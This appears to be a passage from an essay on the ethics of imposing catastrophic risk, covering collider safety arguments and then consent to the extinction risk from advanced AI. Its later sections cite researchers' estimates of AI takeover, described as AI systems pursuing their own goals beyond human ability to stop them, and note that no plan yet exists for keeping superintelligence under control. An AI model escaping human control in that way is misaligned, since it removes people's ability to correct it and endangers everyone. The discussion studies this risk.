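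CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather pay for safer facilities than take "the risk of prohibiting research". He is right that a ban has risks too, since more people would die in a natural pandemic if the ban left the world less prepared. But officials would only have allowed those deaths, so someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it could support the ban even if it led to slightly more deaths than it prevented. A consequentialist could not support it in that case, and would need better numbers than anyone has to know whether the ban would save lives overall.

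The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews.

The government gives bystanders a small role by encouraging universities to include local residents on the committees that first review risky projects, but a pandemic would not stay local. The policy also does not ban privately funded research. The advisers' working group recommended in 2016 that oversight cover all such research, whoever pays for it, but ten years later the government has only promised to explore the idea. A company that takes no federal money can therefore continue, although a virus that escaped from its laboratory would endanger the same people. Those people may not know about the work. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in 2014 that even governments found out about such experiments in other countries by reading the results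 in a scientific journal.

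## Particle colliders and the comparison with cosmic rays

A particle collider drives two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light, and some people fear that the debris could destroy the Earth. But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. This gives physicists who build colliders a much longer record to consult than the records of laboratory accidents, which are too patchy to show how likely a laboratory pandemic is.

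The dispute concerns two machines. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was built to collide gold nuclei and was being prepared for operation in 1999. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, mostly collides protons and first ran in 2008.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, physicists had a similar worry that an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and spread the reaction around the world. Three Manhattan Project scientists presented their calculations in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. Fusing nitrogen releases energy, but hot air also loses energy as radiation. The scientists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure, and still found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at any temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting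 the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The scientists also admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report contains no such estimate. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, suggested that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too high. Compton also said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk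 of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths, so he must have thought that a chance this small hardly mattered.

### Black holes, strangelets and a new vacuum

The first feared event is a black hole that swallows the Earth. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, particles in a collider attract each other far too weakly to form one. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger at tiny distances, so the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) acknowledged in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that no experiment had yet been sensitive enough to detect this process directly. If the black holes didn't evaporate, one might settle inside the Earth and grow.

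A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how a negatively charged strangelet might attract a nucleus, absorb it and grow. Once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth, and it might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for such a disaster and consider each one unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps would have to last long enough to do damage, their charge would have to be negative, and the collider would have to be able to make them.

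The third possibility, vacuum decay, would destroy more than the Earth. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a collision created a small bubble of lower-energy vacuum, the bubble would expand at the speed of light and change the properties of the particles that make up all known matter. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) reports that the standard theory of particle physics seems to allow a lower state. But triggering the change would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, and even ultra-high-energy collisions are extraordinarily unlikely to produce them.

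In 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about the risk of black holes at RHIC. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not a credible danger, but that the collider might produce strangelets. Although Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", newspapers took up the story and public alarm began. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek and Jaffe, to review the dangers.

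### Counting natural collisions

The safety argument begins by working out which cosmic rays match the LHC. Ellis and colleagues provide the figures.

1. The LHC's design energy is 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) per proton, or 14 TeV per collision. This is about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, concentrated in a far smaller space.
2. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match a collision energy of E, it needs an energy of about E² / 2m, where m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 0.00094 TeV. For the LHC that is 14² / 0.00188, or about 100,000 TeV, which is 10^17 electronvolts.
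3. About 250,000 cosmic rays with at least this energy hit the Earth every second. Over 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10^22.
4. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expected to record about 10^17 collisions in its lifetime. The Earth has therefore been through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.
5. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has been through about a billion. The stars of the visible universe have been through about 10^31.

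A separate count in *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives about twice as many collisions on the Earth, which makes little difference to the argument.

The Earth's survival is less reassuring on its own than these numbers suggest. The rule of three, which applied to laboratory infections, puts the upper limit at about 3 / *n* after *n* trials without a disaster. Treating each LHC programme as one trial gives these limits:

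| What has survived | Equivalent LHC programmes | Upper limit on the LHC's total risk | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 240,000 |
| The Sun | 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 24 |
| Stars in the visible universe | 10^31 | 3 in 10^31 | Practically none |

Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the stars. But all three limits depend on the natural collisions being equivalent to the LHC's in every relevant way.

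The comparison is simplest for vacuum decay, because a bubble formed anywhere would have spread. Hut's *Vacuum Stability* summarises the calculation that he and Martin Rees published in 1983. They counted cosmic-ray collisions in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. Jaffe and colleagues updated the count to about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies, compared with about 2 × 10^11 planned at RHIC. Dividing the second number by the first gives a limit of 2 × 10^-36 on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. Gold nuclei are much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the limit for gold is weaker, at 2 × 10^-26. Even if the limit for gold were too low by a factor of a trillion, the chance would be at most 2 in 100 trillion.

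### Debris slow enough to stay

The risk from black holes and strangelets depends partly on their speed. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on and their momentum cancels out, so some of the debris may move slowly. When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, the debris flies on at nearly the speed of light. A black hole made at the LHC might therefore stay in the Earth, while one made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through. A slow strangelet might also survive hitting a nucleus, which would probably break up a fast one.

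One argument for the safety of the RHIC collider is that cosmic rays haven't destroyed the Moon. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei have struck iron on its surface about 10^28 times, though most of these collisions had less energy than RHIC's. But the Moon's survival gives no useful limit on the risk if dangerous strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC's energies, and only at rest relative to the collision.

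Dar and colleagues looked instead at cosmic rays that hit each other nearly head-on in space. Any slow strangelets they produced would drift in the gas between stars, and some would end up in new stars. A strangelet would convert its star into strange matter, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae every thousand years, so strangelets can't be destroying many stars. From this they concluded that each RHIC collision has less than a 1 in 10^19 chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, RHIC's yearly risk would be below 2 in a billion.

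This argument has a gap too. A strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second might do its damage at RHIC but decay in space long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this, but relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that RHIC couldn't make dangerous strangelets. They also pointed out that inventing a strangelet that escapes the astronomical limits doesn't make it more likely to exist. RHIC's results later strengthened their case. Ellis and colleagues report that its collisions behave like a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, and compare making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace.

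*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) deals with the same problem for black holes. Most black holes formed in these collisions would start out electrically charged, which would slow them as they passed through matter. The Earth could stop the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, so the survival of both suggests that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral black hole could pass through either. But a stable black hole could become neutral only if Hawking radiation failed while a closely related quantum process still removed its charge, and no known theory allows that.

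They studied this case anyway, using white dwarfs and neutron stars, remnants of dead stars that are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. They assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside the stars. If space-time has six dimensions, a trapped black hole could consume the Earth within tens of thousands of years, but cosmic rays would also have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs long ago, and astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. With seven dimensions, consuming the Earth would take at least 6 billion years. With eight or more, it would take about 100 billion years, far longer than the Sun will last, though even these slow-growing black holes would consume a neutron star within about ten million years.

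Mangano also belonged to the five-person group that wrote CERN's 2008 safety review, and four of the five worked in CERN's theory division. The review is therefore not an independent check on the black hole paper, although that doesn't make the group's calculations wrong.

### Only survivors can count

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raises a different objection. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived so far, however often planets are destroyed. If vacuum decay typically sterilised each part of the universe every 10,000 years, the inhabitants of an extremely lucky planet would still look back on a long and peaceful history. On this view, the survival of the Earth and the Sun is poor evidence of safety.

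The objection is much weaker when the evidence comes from objects whose destruction people could have survived. Mercury, Jupiter and Neptune have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and many stars more than 10 billion years old are still shining. But nobody could watch vacuum decay destroy a distant star, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light from the star's destruction.

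Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how frequent such catastrophes could be. If they were frequent, few regions of space would have survived that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once every billion years. Natural collisions that could trigger one are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in colliders, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year.

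*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that how often planets are destroyed generally cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. If the danger begins only once a planet exists, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving for any given number of years. The inference works only if the catastrophe also stops new planets from forming. This is a serious problem for applying the method to strangelets, but seemingly less of one for vacuum decay, which would prevent planets from forming later across a whole region of space.

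### How small is small enough

Even a sound upper limit on the risk of catastrophe may not be low enough. Dar and colleagues' main limit was 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. Kent multiplied this by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The same calculation gives 60,000 for the weakest limit from Jaffe and colleagues, 1 in 100,000. An earlier version of their report had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they removed after Kent objected.

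Kent stressed that these were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk might well be zero. But if a limit is the only reassurance available, a risk as high as that limit has to be acceptable. Kent thought the US government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula, one of the physicists who calculated the limit of 2 in 100 million, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. It is hard to see why, since a small chance of killing everyone is surely worse than the same chance of killing one person.

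Kent derived an acceptable risk limit from British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk to the most exposed people below 1 in a million. An accident might typically kill about five of them, so the rules allow about 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by a world population of 6 billion gives a limit of roughly 1 in 10^15 a year for a risk of killing everyone. Kent calculated that counting future lives would lower this limit to 1 in 10^22 if humanity could otherwise last a billion years.

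This calculation treats the waste rules as a cap on total expected deaths. But someone could read them as a cap on the risk to each person. A collider with a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone would then just meet the standard, even though it would cause 6,000 expected deaths a year. The risk allowed under the two readings differs by a factor of about a billion. A consequentialist has good reason to prefer Kent's cap on total expected deaths. An ex ante contractualist who compares objections one person at a time may find the cap on individual risk more natural, but would still require the collider to offer people something in return.

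Kent accepted that physics might lead to discoveries that save many lives, and that this could justify some risk. But a laboratory that relies on this argument has to say that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. Kent also wanted society to agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone builds a collider, and to consult experts with no stake in the experiment.

### When the safety argument is wrong

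A safety argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the effect in a formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the probability of disaster (X) given that the report's safety argument is sound (A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then:

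P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000. Almost all the risk comes from the second term, which covers a possible flaw, so a lower figure in the report would barely reduce the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano once put the chance of the LHC causing a black hole disaster below 10^-40. Using that figure with the same chance of a flaw, the total would still be about 1 in a million.

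A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they overlooked a reaction involving lithium and the yield was 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem of observer selection. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking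 that current accelerators couldn't make black holes.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |

If an engineer finds an arithmetical error in a proof that a bridge is safe, the bridge will probably still stand. Similarly, a mistake in the supernova argument wouldn't make strangelets stable or negatively charged. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, but think this puts the burden of proof on the laboratory. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance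 of disaster given a flaw must still be below about 0.15%. They wanted a reason to believe it is that low, and the four unlikely conditions for a strangelet disaster seem to provide at least part of one. The thousandfold increase in the example therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real colliders.

Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument and find that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of 1 in a billion is correct, the risk is still about 1 in 10 million.

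Independent arguments can reduce the danger. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, the total risk would fall to about 2 in a billion. Giddings and Mangano offer this kind of protection, since their argument about dense stars is needed only if black holes lose their charge and do not evaporate. But Kent warns that theoretical and astronomical arguments often rely on some of the same physics, so one mistake could undermine both.

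### The collider lawsuits

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho also sued CERN, the US Department of Energy and others in a federal court in Hawaii, asking it to halt the LHC until further safety studies were complete. The judge dismissed the case that September because the American contribution to the LHC was too small for US environmental law to apply. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury and that the US government did not control the collider. Neither court decided whether the LHC was safe.

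European courts also rejected legal challenges. In August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the LHC. In 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted her government to intervene. It held that she had not coherently explained how the collider could cause the disaster she feared, and that the size of that disaster did not excuse her from doing so.

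The German court's requirement is reasonable, because otherwise anyone could stop any activity by imagining a large enough catastrophe. The American ruling on injury is more troubling, because if only people who have already suffered a concrete harm can sue, nobody can sue in time to prevent extinction. The nonprofits suing AI developers in California may face the same objection.

### Evidence and permission

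People have used nature in two ways to defend colliders. The cosmic-ray argument uses it as evidence of safety: if similar collisions have happened many times in nature without harm, the collider is probably harmless too. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed what Kent calls the "asteroid test", which uses a natural risk to set the limit on acceptable risk. By Kent's figures, asteroids have roughly a 1 in a billion chance of causing human extinction each year, so a collider passes the test if it adds less risk than that.

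This is the sheer size fallacy again. Kent objects that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

The LHC shows the difference between comparing a risk with natural exposure and using nature as evidence of safety. At its design rate, the LHC would produce about 2,500 times as many of these high-energy collisions each year in its two main detectors as cosmic rays cause on the whole Earth. A comparison with natural exposure would therefore count against it. The cosmic-ray argument still works because it relies on billions of years of collisions on many stars as evidence that each collision is harmless, in which case adding more adds no risk.

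### No cosmic rays for AI

The cosmic-ray argument works only if a natural process resembles the new technology, has happened a great many times, and would have left visible traces if it had caused a disaster. Advanced AI has no comparable natural precedent. Physicists can match a collider's collisions to those of cosmic rays by energy and the particles involved, but nothing in nature trains a model on human writing and connects it to the internet. The closest natural example of a highly capable general intelligence may be humanity, which is only one case and not a reassuring one, because people have driven other species extinct. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude from their limit any danger that appears only after people develop a certain technology.

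AI's own record can't provide the assurance that cosmic rays provide for colliders. If developers had released 300 frontier models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the risk from the next one at no more than about 1%, which could still mean 80 million expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction. This limit also assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones. Cosmic rays can have up to 1,000 times the energy needed to match the LHC, so their record includes collisions more energetic than the LHC's. AI's record includes only existing models, although the main worry is about more capable ones.

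If a report that puts a risk at 1 in a billion contains a hidden flaw, the true risk can hardly be much lower but could be much higher. An estimate like Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, however, could easily be too high or too low.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The engineers had no large set of test launches to draw on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that decision-makers often have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. It also considers "Pascal's mugging", the worry that anyone could demand action against a minuscule risk by claiming that the disaster would be large enough. That worry has some force against the more far-fetched collider scenarios but hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities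 people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

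## AI developers and the consent of everyone else

If the risk of an AI disaster is far from tiny, AI developers need a better defence than the physicists at CERN did. The consent of the people at risk could provide one, but Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the developers have hardly asked anyone for it.

Häggström imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close relatives. The driver sees a canal bridge starting to lift and asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He sees three differences: nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster, the possible gains and losses are far larger, and the driver asked first, while Altman did not.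 He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

The difference in stakes is the least convincing of these. A 1% chance of death reduces the life expectancy of a passenger with 40 years left by nearly five months, and she gains only five minutes. Someone who faces the same risk from AI might get a cure for cancer. A large enough benefit could make the risk worth taking, so the charge depends mostly on the lack of permission. Passengers who survived the jump could still complain if the driver hadn't asked them. People could likewise object to the risk from AI even though OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and more capable models and humanity has survived.

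### What developers and researchers say about the risk

People who build AI often warn about its dangers. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger added that the company still had no plan for keeping human control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

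*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board, as saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. He told Patel in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), that he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, speaking as a private citizen.

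Estimates from larger groups are also high, though some are much lower than these. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
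|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction | Not stated | 10% to 20% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, if development continues as fast as possible | AI takeover | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Saeri's experts, on AI with dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | Five years | 21.5% |
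| Tournament forecasters | Human extinction | This century | About 3% |

Only three of the seven rows clearly concern extinction. Christiano thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, which is different from everyone dying, and a $100 billion loss might kill nobody. Even so, the figures are far above any risk regulators accept elsewhere. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year for every person on Earth, a hundred times the British limit for people who live beside a large industrial plant.

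These people could be wrong, and some have a stake in the answer. Axios reports that some readers took Hubinger's post for marketing, since it came weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But a developer's estimate matters morally even if it is too high. A developer who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can't claim, as the landowner in *Nichols v Marsland* did, that the disaster was unforeseeable. Similarly, someone who pulls the trigger of a gun he believes is loaded can't excuse himself because the chamber turns out to be empty.

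### A veto for eight billion people

The strictest kind of consent comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a single patient can veto a treatment against the will of many expert physicians. If the same rule applied to AI, any one of eight billion people could stop it. Even if each person had only a one in a million chance of refusing, about 8,000 people would refuse.

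Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't carry over to large engineering projects. Giving everyone a veto would stop nearly all of them, and he thought that anything weaker isn't informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. This problem of paralysis is less serious for extinction risks, because a government could require unanimous consent only for activities with an appreciable chance of killing everyone. That rule wouldn't affect everyday activities or most of modern industry.

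Requiring unanimous consent would still be a bad rule. In the earlier choice between a 1.1% risk from an asteroid and a 1% risk from a machine, one person's refusal could keep everyone at the higher risk. Babies can't consent to anything either. Häggström concludes that giving everyone a veto would amount to a blanket ban, which even he thinks is probably too much.

Hansson's deeper objection was that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should also help decide what the proposals are. A poll asking whether OpenAI should release its next model would have this flaw, because people who answered yes might have preferred a slower release, or a specialised medical AI that couldn't take over.

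### Customers, employees and investors

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2015) considers three models of consent to deliberate changes to the climate: explicit, implied and hypothetical. Häggström thinks geoengineering may be the closest comparison to superhuman AI, because it could also affect almost everyone.

People give implied consent through what they do, as a patient does by holding out an arm for a blood test. The patient knows what the needle is for and can avoid it by keeping her arm by her side. An AI developer has weaker grounds for saying that its customers agreed to the risk by using its products. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has accepted that the recipe may be bad, but she may never have heard that the company's next model could kill her. Using a cookbook instead wouldn't protect her from that risk.

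| Group | Knows about the extinction risk | Chose to take part | Could escape the risk by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Investors | Yes, if they read the prospectus | Yes | No |
| Customers | Some do | Mostly, unless an employer requires it | No |
| Everyone else | Some do | No | No |

Coxon knew far more about AI than most people and left the industry, but he is in as much danger as before. Axios compares the situation to a head of safety at Boeing warning that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison understates the problem with AI, because people who are worried about an aircraft can choose not to fly on it.

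Investors get the most careful warning about AI's risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reader who dislikes those risks can protect her savings by not buying the shares, but a catastrophe could still kill her. People who will never own shares face the same danger, and securities law doesn't require anyone to warn them.

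Employees, investors and paying customers help create the risk, and some profit from it, so they may have less right to complain if things go wrong. But they can't consent on behalf of a farmer who has never used the product, any more than a passenger who wants to jump the bridge can consent for the others in the car.

### An operation on everyone

Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give if they were informed and thought clearly. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the best case for it. He compares AI to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The patient will die fairly soon without the operation, but with it she may die today or live for many more years. Bostrom thinks everyone is in her position, because about 170,000 people die every day and ageing will kill most of the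 rest.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. His simplest calculation starts from an average of 40 remaining years of life. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if:

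(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the potential benefit is so large. If AI medicine added only 20 years to each life, the average person's threshold would fall to 33%, and thresholds would vary widely with age.

| Person | Years left without the AI | Limit if it adds 20 years | Limit if life expectancy becomes 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
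| Aged 20 | 60 | 25% | 96% |
| Average | 40 | 33% | 97% |
| Aged 85 | 5 | 80% | 99.6% |

Bostrom acknowledges that life expectancy isn't all that matters. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, so his later models give less weight to years in the far future. They also allow for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it.

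Even on his terms, a pause can be worth it. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean up to 62 million deaths that a launch could have prevented, or about 0.8% of the world's population. By this rough calculation, the pause would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If a year of safety work cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would prevent 80 million expected deaths. The 62 million figure assumes that a successful launch would end death from disease and old age almost overnight, so the actual number of deaths from waiting is probably lower.

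The comparison with surgery also assumes that the surgeon knows how to operate, and patients would be unlikely to choose one who expressed the doubts that some AI researchers have about controlling superintelligence. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control.

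Above all, the patient has to agree. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious and can't wait. If she is awake and says no, they may not operate, even if they are right that the operation would lengthen her life. Most people can answer for themselves, so Bostrom's calculation can't replace their consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He suspects the average person would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. That is a guess, and an 85-year-old with cancer might gladly accept. But a person can have good reasons to refuse that life expectancy leaves out, such as wanting her grandchildren to have children.

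Launching the AI would also be an operation on eight billion people at once. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. If AI would add 20 years to each life and had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the 85-year-old in the table would gain from the launch and the 20-year-old would lose. One patient's consent does not permit a surgeon to operate on other patients, so the 85-year-old's consent would not permit a launch that also endangers the 20-year-old.

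A good reply is that people who die of disease during a pause haven't agreed to the pause either. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years. Amodei has cited this loss to explain his sense of urgency. A consequentialist would count deaths from delay and deaths from AI equally, and would choose whichever course leads to fewer deaths.

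Defenders of rights can answer that a dying man may accept any risk to himself, but his illness doesn't entitle anyone to endanger his neighbours without asking them. Police may likewise stop a driver from rushing a sick passenger to hospital along a crowded pavement. This argument is less convincing if the risk to the neighbours is tiny, or if a ban also blocks research that endangers nobody. It is more convincing if safer methods could provide much of the benefit. Bostrom notes, for example, that specialised AI might slow ageing before anyone deploys superintelligence, and that most people could then wait much longer for it.

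### A 2% risk, 35 times

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named a figure he would accept. In a 2023 blog post that Häggström discusses, Aaronson proposed that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would tolerate for the sake of continued AI development. He set his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. (Faust staked only his own soul, so the name is a little generous.)

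Natural catastrophes can't justify a 2% risk from AI, since Ord's estimates of them for a century add up to a risk about 200 times smaller. The argument is stronger for human-made dangers, because his estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change add up to about 3.5%. On these numbers, an AI that removed all three dangers would be worth a 2% risk, but AI could also make engineered pandemics more likely by helping people design them.

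Häggström gives no figure for an acceptable risk, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits. He also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he can presumably take it again with GPT-6, and so can every other company with each of its releases. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98^n. After 35 releases it is about 49%, so extinction would be more likely than survival.

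| Risk per release | Survival after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Five companies that each released three models a year would reach 35 releases in just over two years. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The risks may well not be independent. Suppose the 2% reflects doubt about whether this kind of AI is deadly at all. Then either the first release kills everyone or no release does, and the total would stay at 2% however many models companies released. But later models are more capable, so each could be more dangerous than the last. The 49% shows how quickly small risks can add up, but it isn't a forecast.

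Each company could truthfully say that its own release was within the limit, even as the total risk passed 50%. A person who had agreed to a 2% risk once would not have agreed to that. She would need a way to change her mind between releases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar point about democratic control of AI in general, arguing that legitimacy depends partly on the public's ability to revoke its consent. The public loses that ability for a model once its weights are published, because nobody can recall them.

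### If one company stops

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. This is probably the developers' strongest argument, because if it is right, a careful company makes everyone safer by building dangerous AI.

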